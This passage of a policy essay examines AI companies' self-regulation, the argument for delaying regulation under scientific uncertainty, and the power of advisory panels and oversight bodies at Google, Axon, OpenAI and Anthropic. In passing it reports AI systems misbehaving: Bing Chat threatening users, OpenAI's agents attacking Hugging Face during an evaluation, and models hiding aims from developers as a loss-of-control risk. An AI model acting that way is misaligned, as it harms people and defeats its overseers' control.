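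King later took a more favourable view of the programme. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, he cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise", and says that more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. His opinion is informed, but he has a stake in this account. To show whether outside checks made the difference, a study would need to compare members' emissions with other firms' before and after certification.

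King and Lenox cited American nuclear power as a case where self-regulation seems to have worked. The political scientist Joseph Rees credited the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. A government regulator backed the institute, which twice gave the regulator its findings about members. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox inferred that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders". However, the nuclear industry also had fewer firms and less competition, which may also explain some of its success. Frontier AI also has few firms, but they compete harder.

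### The case for promises not yet kept

Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen, who study corporate social responsibility (CSR), think critics are too quick to condemn a gap between what an organisation says and what it does. They call an organisation's descriptions of itself "aspirational talk" when its practice can't yet match them. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), they argued that such gaps can stimulate improvement.

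In *Talk-action Dynamics*, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2021) rely on the philosophers' sense of "performative", in which a company that announces a goal has committed itself to something, at least in other people's eyes. They stress that the company doesn't control what happens next. Employees can quote the goal to a reluctant manager, and critics can quote it to the press. BP's slogan "Beyond Petroleum" drew parodies and increased the pressure on the company to give up fossil fuels. Even an excuse can help critics, because a company that says it is behind schedule has acknowledged that it has one.

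There is some evidence that a company's public statements can change its practices. One study found that Shell's idealised talk about sustainable development forced it into dialogue with its critics and eventually led it to revise what it did. Another found that corporate social responsibility (CSR) managers at the drug company Novo Nordisk acted as "internal activists" and changed how other managers understood the issues. In Lisa Koep's interviews with CSR professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States, one executive said that public statements act as a "commitment device", according to Emerald Publishing's *Companies need to be ambitious with their CSR strategies. This is why*. These studies make the mechanism believable, but they can't establish how often it works or whether Shell would have changed anyway under the same criticism.

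A rule that companies may announce only what they already do would also discourage them from setting any goal they might miss. Some AI writing is openly aspirational. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people who worked at Google, says that its recommendations don't describe how any company acts today. But Christensen and his co-authors acknowledge that managers tend to word corporate aspirations as if they were already true, to motivate staff and impress outsiders. A reader who takes such a statement as a description of current practice has been misled about safety, even if the company later makes it true.

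*Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), a theoretical article by Christensen and colleagues, acknowledges that aspirational talk can fail to change what companies do. Large chocolate makers have declared their support for ending child slavery, yet cheap cocoa from West Africa still depended on child labour when the article was written. Vague goals make failure easier because a company can reinterpret them to fit whatever it has done. The article also warns, plausibly, that employees disengage when managers keep repeating claims that staff can see are untrue. The company then loses the people best placed to hold it to its word.

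### What would tell the two views apart

Both camps expect improvement only if people outside management keep up the pressure. King and Lenox think this pressure requires penalties, and outsiders who know enough to apply them. Christensen and colleagues think public expectation can be enough if staff and critics take the goal seriously, demand action and can see the company's reasons for any delay. Brunsson expects a promise to weaken the pressure by calming people down, while Christensen and colleagues think it can give people a basis for demanding action.

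Responsible Care counts against the optimists, but not decisively. Its members had public principles, regular meetings and some peer pressure, yet after six years they were improving no faster than anyone else. Defenders of aspirational talk could reply that the codes set no numerical targets that anyone could demand members meet, or that the whole industry benefited, as the faster improvement outside the programme might suggest. They could also say that six years was too short. That reply is fair once, but if defenders can always ask for more time, no failure could ever count against their theory, so someone has to set the deadline in advance.

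Suppose several developers promise to have outsiders test their internal models by a certain date, while others under similar criticism promise nothing. If Brunsson is right, journalists and legislators will go easier on the first group, but those companies will let testers in no sooner than the others. If Christensen and colleagues are right, people will keep quoting the promise, and the companies that made it will let testers in sooner. There are too few frontier developers for a statistical study like King and Lenox's, so internal records would matter more. The most useful would be minutes of a meeting where someone cited the promise to object to a launch, along with a record of what the company did next.

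## Uncertainty as a reason not to regulate

A company that has kept all its promises can still ask lawmakers to wait, on the ground that nobody yet understands the risks of AI well enough to write good laws about them. The argument has four steps:

1. The science of AI risk is young.
2. Rules built on young science are likely to be badly aimed.
3. A badly aimed rule costs more than waiting.
4. Governments should therefore rely on voluntary measures for now.

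A company that cites uncertainty as a reason not to regulate AI is asking the government to be humble. The company may be sincere, and its argument may be right. But its humility is performative if it applies its doubts to laws and not to its own products.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI argued

Anthropic made the argument most clearly in 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to adopt a safety and security protocol, test well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that a model wouldn't cause a catastrophe, and consider guidance from state agencies. The state could have sued a developer that didn't meet these requirements, even if its model had harmed nobody.

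Anthropic (2024) told the legislature in a letter of 23 July that it didn't support the bill as written. It called AI safety "a nascent field where best practices are the subject of original scientific research". Its leaders had spent months on their own safety framework but still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic saw a substantial risk that the state would "simply be wrong" about how to prevent a catastrophe, and warned against "locking the industry in" to poor practices.

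Anthropic wrote that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, and it proposed a narrower law. Developers would have to publish a safety protocol but could decide what went into it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only against an imminent catastrophe or against companies that had no protocol, didn't follow theirs or lied about it. If a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability.

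Legislators adopted many of Anthropic's amendments and rejected many others. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

The next year Anthropic endorsed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, and praised it for using disclosure requirements instead of "prescriptive technical mandates". In KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said precise tests would have been too rigid for such a fast-moving field and would soon have become outdated. He also thought SB 53 could go further. A company that had objected only to the prescriptive parts of SB 1047 would behave this way. But a company that wanted an easy law might too, since SB 53 resembles Anthropic's proposal of July 2024, and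 Senator Wiener's office presented it as writing the companies' voluntary commitments into law.

OpenAI's record also complicates the charge that companies use uncertainty to avoid regulation. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), sent to a US federal agency, supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. It described voluntary commitments as something companies could make before new laws took full effect. In a March 2024 comment to the same agency on models that anyone can download, OpenAI (2024) wrote that "the science of AI risk evaluations is nascent" and strongly supported the "voluntary innovation-friendly and science-first approach" of the US AI Safety Institute. The second comment doesn't mention licensing, but it answered a narrower question, so it doesn't show that OpenAI had changed its mind. OpenAI's representative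 has since signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, and the company has explained how its practices fit the European and Californian rules, though complying with a law is weaker evidence of support than campaigning for it.

### Why the evidence is thin

The first premise is true. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which a model's performance on tests before release doesn't reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, can produce different results depending on who is on the team, what instructions they get and how many attempts they make.

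*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the evidence is thin partly because companies control so much of it. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind it. Companies also have a legal reason to keep quiet. The paper quotes a guide for businesses warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw can later help the other side in a lawsuit.

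Even researchers with full access would find some harms easier to study than others. Developers can train a model not to insult a social group and check that it doesn't, but subtler biases in how it describes people are harder to detect. Other dangers leave no record until they cause a disaster. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. A government that waits for evidence will therefore mostly see what companies disclose and what is easy to measure.

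Yew and Judge accuse developers of describing the same evaluations in two ways. In their safety frameworks, Anthropic has written that evaluations provide "strong evidence" about a model's skills, and OpenAI has said they should detect dangerous capabilities with "high precision and high recall". Yet both companies have called the science nascent when commenting on public policy. Yew and Judge think the two descriptions reinforce each other. Calling evaluations rigorous makes voluntary if-then commitments look sufficient, while calling the science nascent makes more research the next step, which gives evaluations more authority without making anything binding.

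Yew and Judge's evidence is stronger against OpenAI than against Anthropic. In its March 2024 comment, which they date to 2023, OpenAI presents its *Preparedness Framework* as a "science-based approach" to deciding what it may deploy, and later in the comment calls evaluations nascent. They also quote Anthropic's statement in its August letter that the field's youth "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". But that statement comes from a list of SB 1047's benefits, and Anthropic goes on to argue that the bill would push companies to invest in safety science. Yew and Judge quote some of this too, but they don't mention that Anthropic thought the bill was probably worth having. Anthropic's July letter would have been a better example.

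The two descriptions can also both be true. A company can replace a flawed test within a week, but a legislature may need years, so a test might be good enough for a company's policy and still not belong in a statute. That explains why a company might oppose writing its tests into law, but not why the public should be reassured when an immature test finds nothing.

### Rules that need less science

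How poorly targeted a rule is likely to be depends on what it requires. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, since registration, risk reports and incident reports would produce some of the missing knowledge.

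Ren and colleagues found that some safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, track general capability. If California had required every large model in 2024 to reach a set score on TruthfulQA, the most capable models would have been the easiest to approve, and they may also be the most dangerous. A duty to report serious incidents wouldn't have depended on the benchmark.

Casper and colleagues list 15 such goals, including independent risk assessments, public documentation and protection for whistleblowers. By their assessment in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United Kingdom only one, a national AI institute. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined had explicitly empowered courts to compare a developer's safety documents with those of its peers.

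Companies may reply that these duties are burdensome or will lead to harsher laws. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers have already promised to carry out the most demanding ones. They add that disclosures would lead to harsher laws only if the contents persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy should not be protected from information about what it is consuming.

The second answer is convincing, but the first underestimates how process rules can fail. Casper and colleagues consider the burden of registering a few companies unnecessarily, and reasonably call it negligible. They say less about the danger that documents will replace the safety work they describe, as happened with some of the anti-discrimination procedures Edelman studied. A court that compares developers' documents may favor the developer whose documents are best written. Independent assessments would help if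 the assessors test the systems as well as read about them.

In its August letter, Anthropic also recommended adaptable rules, such as a duty to have a safety process without detailed instructions on what it must contain. It thought prescriptive rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once best practices were better established. But it also expected that AI could enable serious misuse in cybersecurity and biology in as little as one to three years. If both forecasts were right, the misuse could come before the best practices, which was a good reason to want some binding rules in the meantime. Anthropic asked for transparency requirements and stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes.

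### When waiting pays

Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The third premise assumes that acting early is the worse mistake, but that depends on how likely and how severe the harms of each mistake are.

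Let *q* be the chance that a rule passed now is badly aimed, and *q*′ the chance after *t* years of learning. Let *M* be the cost of a badly aimed rule, and *h* the harm per year that a rule passed now could be expected to prevent. On average, waiting saves (*q* − *q*′)*M* by making a bad rule less likely, and costs *h* · *t* in harm. It pays only if

(*q* − *q*′)*M* > *h* · *t*

In an invented example, a rule passed today has an even chance of being badly aimed (*q* = 0.5). Two years of research would cut this to *q*′ = 0.3, and a badly aimed rule does harm *M* = 10. The units don't matter as long as *M* and *h* use the same ones. Waiting then reduces the expected harm from a badly aimed rule by 2, and whether that justifies the delay depends on the yearly harm, *h*. The last two rows of the table each change one other number.

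| Case | Saved by waiting | Harm while waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm (*h* = 2) | 2 | 4 | Act now |
| Mild harm (*h* = 0.5) | 2 | 1 | Wait |
| Mild harm, but little learning (*q*′ = 0.45) | 0.5 | 1 | Act now |
| Mild harm, but a bad rule costs little (*M* = 2) | 0.4 | 1 | Act now |

The argument for waiting succeeds in the second row, where harm is mild, research is productive and a bad rule does a lot of damage. The third row shows that waiting helps only if someone learns something and lawmakers hear about it. Yew and Judge cite reporting that the UK's AI institute often doesn't disclose its test results, or whether companies acted on them, for security and intellectual property reasons. Those may be good reasons, but unpublished results do little to help a legislature elsewhere write a better law.

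The last row corresponds roughly to a disclosure rule, which would probably prevent less harm directly than a ban. But with *M* = 2, it only has to prevent more than 0.2 a year to be worth passing now. It may also speed up the learning that later rules depend on.

Uncertainty about the harm doesn't by itself favour waiting. If the yearly harm *h* is equally likely to be 2 or 0.5, its average is 1.25, so a two-year wait causes an expected harm of 2.5, which is more than the 2 it saves. So a lawmaker who says "we don't know how dangerous this is" hasn't given a reason to wait unless the likely harms are mostly mild.

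The harm may also grow. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that when a risk spreads exponentially, the downsides of delay often multiply, while those of acting early often just add up. Suppose that in the mild case the wait lasts three years and *q*′ is still 0.3. If the harm stays at 0.5 a year, it totals 1.5, and waiting is still the better choice. If it doubles each year, it totals 0.5 + 1 + 2 = 3.5, and acting early is better. Not every AI risk spreads exponentially, and the article leaves particular settings to future work.

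The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applied similar reasoning to loss of control, the possibility that AI systems will come to operate outside anyone's control. If progress is extremely fast and models commonly hide aims that conflict with their developers', there may be too little time to prepare once the risk is clear. The report added that policymakers must weigh the cost of preparing and the possibility that the danger will never materialise.

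The best argument for waiting depends on *M* being large. Once a rule exists, companies build departments around it and officials make careers of enforcing it, so it may last long after experts have stopped believing in it. Another risk is political. Anthropic thought one of the worst things that could happen to the field was for people to associate catastrophic-risk regulation with "burdensome or illogical rules". Both risks are serious, but legislators can reduce them by giving a rule an expiry date or letting an agency update its technical parts.

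### The tobacco and climate precedents

Industries have often used real scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues, drawing on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describe this pattern in the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies promoted research that cast doubt on the danger and told the public there wasn't yet enough evidence to act.

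Casper and colleagues print three similar-sounding statements with the subject removed and ask readers to guess which is about AI. A cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965 wanted no action unless it was "supported by reasonably positive evidence". Fred Singer wrote in 1990 that the science of global warming was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The third statement is from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress criticized SB 1047's "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run the company's campaign of delay, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

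The resemblance shows that the argument is easy to abuse, but not that it is wrong about AI. The doctor could have said the same thing about a harmless product and been right. Unlike the tobacco companies, several frontier developers tell the public that their own products could become catastrophically dangerous.

Not all calls for more evidence come from industry. Casper and colleagues describe the people making them as a varied group of politicians and researchers who often disagree with each other. But Casper and colleagues object to *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), an article by seventeen researchers, because it didn't disclose that five of them had ties to for-profit companies that AI regulation might affect. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. Undisclosed interests don't refute an argument, but they are a reason to read it more carefully.

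The article's vagueness seems the more serious problem. Its four milestones for research and policy include a taxonomy of risks and research on how much AI adds to each. Casper and colleagues reply that nobody could tell when these had been reached, and that a published database of AI risks arguably met the first one already. Someone who asks for more evidence in good faith should be able to say what evidence would be enough, who will collect it and by when, because otherwise the wait could continue indefinitely.

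### Whether the same doubt slows a release

A company's doubts about evaluations apply to its own releases as well as to proposed laws. This suggests a symmetry test, which a company passes if the doubts it raises against regulation also make it more cautious about releasing models. Suppose a developer tells a legislature that its tests for biological weapons risk miss too much to serve as a legal threshold, then releases a model the same month because those tests found nothing alarming. If the tests miss that much, finding nothing was weak evidence of safety. The developer fails the test because it applied its doubt only to the law.

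Real companies have sometimes done better than this. OpenAI says it was unsure in 2019 whether people would misuse its language model GPT-2, for example to write phishing emails. It released a small version first and the full model only after it had seen no significant misuse, so doubt slowed that release. A year later it offered the more capable GPT-3 only through an online service, where it could restrict access if the model turned out to be harmful. OpenAI acknowledged that it also wanted the revenue, so it is harder to tell how much doubt influenced this decision.

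The developers that added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out dangerous capabilities still released their models. According to Yew and Judge, Anthropic assured customers in 2023 that its new safety framework wouldn't alter current uses of its model Claude or disrupt the availability of its products. That may have been because the existing models were well below the framework's thresholds. Even so, outsiders can't learn much about how strongly a framework constrains a company until it has changed a release that the company wanted to make.

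A company could object that a release is easier to reverse than a law, because it can withdraw an online model in an afternoon while a repeal may take years. This objection is reasonable when the company hosts the model itself, but not when it lets people download the model's weights, the numerical settings that determine how it behaves, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo the harm it has already caused. A company may therefore give its doubt different weight in the two decisions, but it must give it some weight in both.

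Supporters of regulation face the same test. If they say that society should act because it may be underestimating the danger, they should also accept that it may be overestimating it. They could show that they accept this by setting a date to review any new rule and being willing to repeal it.

### What admitting doubt costs

Companies might be reluctant to describe their doubts precisely if they expected doing so to reduce public trust. The Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* says experts and journalists have long assumed that revealing uncertainty has this effect. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using five experiments, one of them a preregistered replication. According to AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*,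 people who saw the uncertainty expressed in numbers became less confident in the figure itself, as they should, but didn't lose trust in its source.

Later work broadly agreed. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) wrote in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* that a growing body of research indicated that openness about statistical uncertainty doesn't undermine credibility. They were less sure that this would apply to the COVID-19 pandemic, when so much was uncertain at once. The same doubt could apply to AI, and readers may also be more suspicious of a company describing its own product than of a news report.

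If the finding does carry over, companies have little excuse for publishing a safety score without an error range. An insincere company could also admit doubt with little loss of trust, so the admission would be weak evidence of sincerity. "We may be wrong" is even less useful because it contains no number. A reader can't tell whether the company thinks a safeguard has a 1 per cent chance of failing or a 40 per cent chance, and can't check later whether its doubts were well calibrated.

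### Professed alarm

Some critics think companies claim authority through alarm as well as through doubt. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines how language expresses and creates power in 75 safety documents from three major developers of generative AI. It finds that the documents present risk as wide-ranging and urgent, and the companies as proactive stewards who manage it through internal committees and "selective calls for regulation". The documents spread responsibility among companies, users and governments without making clear who is accountable. The paper concludes that this language limits outside oversight. Other critics it cites argue that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as misinformation.

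The warnings may nevertheless be sincere and correct. Analyzing their language can show how a warning makes the speaker look, but not whether the danger exists. A doctor who warns of an epidemic also gains authority, and people should still listen. Some of the companies' warnings have also proved correct. In August 2024 Anthropic predicted that serious misuse of AI in cyberattacks might be one to three years away. By February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals and state-associated groups were actively using AI in their operations. Seven months later OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Much of this evidence comes from AI companies themselves, which is a reason to want independent checks but hardly to assume that the danger is invented.

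What a company asks for after it raises the alarm is more informative. OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023, and Anthropic asked for liability in 2024. Both measures would have restricted the companies, although licensing can also keep out smaller competitors. A company that describes the same danger but asks only to be trusted resembles the Christians Niebuhr described, who were proud of their contrition.

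A company that warns that grave danger is near also weakens the case for waiting, because its warning implies that *h* in the inequality above is high or about to rise. The company may sincerely believe that *q* is high as well, because nobody yet knows how to write a good rule. Even then, waiting is better only if a bad rule would do great damage or if research is about to make a good one much more likely, and the company should be able to say which it expects and why. In 2024, Anthropic addressed this problem by recommending rules that it thought would do little damage if they turned out to be wrong.

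## Advisory panels and the decisions they advise on

An institution that admits it doesn't know enough can ask people who know more. Companies and governments often do this through advisory panels, whose advice they may disregard. Good advice can improve a decision. The panel also makes the decision easier to defend, because the institution can say it consulted experts even if it ignored their advice.

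### Where a panel's authority comes from

In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the place of science in law and politics, examined the scientific committees that advise American regulators. The facts were usually incomplete, and somebody had to decide, for example, what tumours in mice on huge doses of a chemical implied for people who eat traces of it. That decision is partly a choice about how much risk to accept, though people often treated the committees as neutral checks on the facts. Jasanoff found that advisers and officials negotiated over which questions counted as scientific, and that outsiders found it harder to challenge an answer once it had that label. She regarded the advice as genuine and thought it worked well when a committee and an agency went back and forth over drafts until both could defend the result.

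AI panels face the same difficulty. Deciding whether safeguards have "sufficiently" reduced a risk requires both engineering knowledge and a judgement about how much danger the public should bear, and engineers have no special authority on the second.

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser at the US housing department, ranked the ways officials involved poor residents in plans for their neighbourhoods. The lowest of her eight rungs was manipulation, in which officials put residents on powerless committees to win their support. Consultation was in the middle, just below placation, in which a few chosen residents could advise but officials still judged the merit of their advice. Residents shared or held power over the decision only on the top three rungs.

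Most AI panels would rank no higher than placation on Arnstein's ladder. The ladder fits them imperfectly, though, because Arnstein was writing about people whose homes were at stake, and a computer science professor has no similar claim to control a company. Whether an expert panel's members hold power matters less than whether a good objection from them can change the result.

### Six points at which influence can be lost

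1. Who appoints the members. An institution that picks its own advisers can leave out people likely to object, and advisers who hope for another term have a reason to be agreeable.
2. Who sets the agenda. If a panel may discuss only what it is sent, it can do excellent work on minor questions.
3. When the institution consults it. Once a company has announced a product, advice can usually change only the details.
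4. What information it gets. A panel that reads a summary by the team seeking approval depends on that team's candour.
5. Whether it may publish. If it may not, the institution decides what the public learns about the advice.
6. What happens when the institution refuses the advice. It may have to stop, to explain itself, or to do nothing at all.

The American Clean Air Act shows that the sixth point doesn't require a veto. The Environmental Protection Agency must consult a scientific committee on its air quality standards, and must explain any important departure from the committee's advice. In 2006 the agency kept its annual limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre, although the committee had recommended 13 to 14. A federal appeals court sent the limit back in 2009 because the agency hadn't adequately explained its choice, and in 2012 the agency lowered it to 12.

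A panel that does badly on all six points may still have influence, perhaps because the chief executive trusts one of its members. But that influence can disappear when either of them leaves, and outsiders have no way to check it.

### Google's council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council with eight members. They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, the former diplomat William Burns, the head of a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. The council was to meet four times that year and discuss subjects such as facial recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

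More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against James because of her positions on transgender people and immigration. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On 4 April Google dissolved the council, which had never met.

The design of Google's advisory council had weaknesses beyond the disputed appointment for which people usually remember it. Google had chosen all the members and had given them no power to stop a project and no right to a reply. Nobody can know whether the council would have influenced anything. Employees, who had no formal role, changed a decision in nine days, although it was about the council rather than a product.

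### The European Commission's expert group

In June 2018, the European Commission appointed 52 members to the expert group on which Thomas Metzinger served. The group, led by a former president of Nokia, was to write ethics guidelines and then recommend policy. By Metzinger's count, four members were ethicists. He and a colleague drafted "red lines" that covered lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens. According to Metzinger, other members first asked them to drop the word "non-negotiable", and industry representatives later got the phrase "red lines" removed. The guidelines published in April 2019 described both uses only as examples of "critical concerns".

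The group did well on two of the six points, since it was consulted early and could publish. But its membership weakened the advice. The group removed a list of red lines from the text before the Commission received it, so the Commission never had to refuse them.

Metzinger's article appeared the same month as the guidelines, and later events reflect better on the group than the article did. In its policy recommendations of June 2019, the group called for a ban on large-scale scoring of individuals, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits certain kinds of social scoring. The group may have contributed to this, though members of the European Parliament and campaigners also pressed for bans. The Act doesn't restrict autonomous weapons, because it doesn't apply to military uses.

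### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and body cameras for the police, set up an AI ethics board of outside experts in 2018. The arrangement worked well at first. In a 2019 report, the board said facial recognition wasn't reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it.

The board later spent more than a year on a proposal to let a few police forces try drones armed with Tasers. In May 2022 it voted eight to four against the trial. Later that month a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and on 2 June Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings. Board members had pleaded with the company to hold back. They objected publicly, and nine resigned within days. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, paused the project.

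Axon's board was better placed than Google's on most of the six points. It knew about the drones early, had time to study them and could publish its views. But Axon did not have to wait for the board, or even answer it, before announcing a larger version of what the board had just rejected.

Axon later set up a different body, an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. The old board's objection in 2019 depended on how well the technology worked then, and Axon says it has improved, so the test doesn't by itself show bad faith. But the old board could have judged whether the technology had improved enough, and Barry Friedman, its former chair, told the Associated Press he worried that the company was moving ahead without enough public debate or expert scrutiny.

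### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group sees more information than any of these panels did, and does so before a release. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find a model's safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasons, and employees may ask for a summary.

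The group is much weaker on appointment and refusal. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone he designates) appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Under the framework, the group must make its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Leadership can reject the group's advice, and it can also decide without asking for it, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

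The framework lets leadership bypass the group even when there is no emergency. It is reasonable to stop a committee that can't agree on a meeting date from delaying an urgent repair, but the framework already has a fast track for emergencies.

In a deposition played in court in May 2026, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, described an episode from before the 2025 framework. She said that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not been telling the truth when he told her that the legal department had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). This is one witness's account, in a lawsuit brought by a competitor, Elon Musk. If her account is right, the board's expertise made no difference to whether leaders consulted it.

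Outsiders know little about who gives the advice. OpenAI didn't name the group's members when it published the framework in April 2025, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* noted. The framework also doesn't require the company to announce when it rejects a recommendation, so outsiders can infer almost nothing about how often this happens from the lack of any well-known case.

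The group also depends on the staff who write the reports it reads. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A reorganisation could reduce the reporting the group receives without changing its formal powers.

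Those powers may also change, because OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework. The group reviews proposed revisions, but again only makes a recommendation to leadership. By November, OpenAI was saying on a public web page that risk determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. That sounds looser than the 2025 text, which has the group review every deployment the framework covers, but the page may just be a careless summary of the same procedure.

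### OpenAI's board committee

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can delay a release, so it isn't strictly an advisory panel. OpenAI created it in May 2024 with Altman among its members. That September, Altman left and OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee with this authority. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

The 2025 framework gives the committee the right to review decisions and demand information, and lets the board reverse decisions. The committee's powers became clearer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under the control of its nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have objected, obtained conditions. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee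 belongs to the nonprofit and has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even if the model is below the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board but may attend all board meetings. OpenAI must tell the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but it can change the Safety Advisory Group's powers on its own.

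At the time, Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). A few days later, Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter, citing confidentiality, had declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release.

In May 2026, Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", and that on many other occasions the committee's requests for more data had ended up delaying a model. He also said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony in its September update and calls it encouraging.

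The testimony is the best evidence here that an internal safety body has changed a frontier developer's decisions. It addresses part of Weissman's complaint, though Kolter didn't say which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what the company fixed in the meantime. A lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays that caused the company little trouble.

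Not For Private Gain has other doubts, because the committee's members are part-time directors and the group found no public sign that they have their own staff. It also isn't known whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". A right to halt a release wouldn't have helped, since the attack came from a test, not a released product. The committee's approval right covers "safety and security" more broadly, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract that defines it.

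When the restructuring took effect, the nonprofit's board and the company's board had the same members, except that Kolter sat only on the nonprofit's. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee quoted in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, pointed out that this undermines the nonprofit's power to dismiss the company's directors, because its directors would mostly be dismissing themselves. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including Kolter, didn't serve on the company's board. By September 2026, with about a month left, OpenAI hadn't named the second, and two directors who joined in July sat on both boards.

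### OpenAI's council on well-being

In October 2025 OpenAI announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, made up of eight specialists in subjects such as psychology, psychiatry and children's use of technology. The council advises on what counts as healthy use of ChatGPT. OpenAI said openly that it would remain responsible for its own decisions, which means the council can't block them.

On the same day, Altman said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that council members had warned the company against the plan, and later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely. The advisers may have contributed to that decision, but staff and investors also had misgivings, and OpenAI was cutting back on side projects at the time. Advice given after a public announcement can still affect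 the outcome, but the company then has to retreat in public, which is harder than never announcing the product.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the company's directors, rising over time to a majority. The trustees own no Anthropic shares that they could profit from as the company grows, and they choose their own successors. The Trust therefore influences Anthropic mainly by choosing who runs it, and seldom by judging a particular model.

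The Trust has used this power to appoint the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, in 2025. In April 2026 it added Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and its appointees became a majority of the board. Outsiders cannot tell whether they have decided anything differently from the directors investors would have picked.

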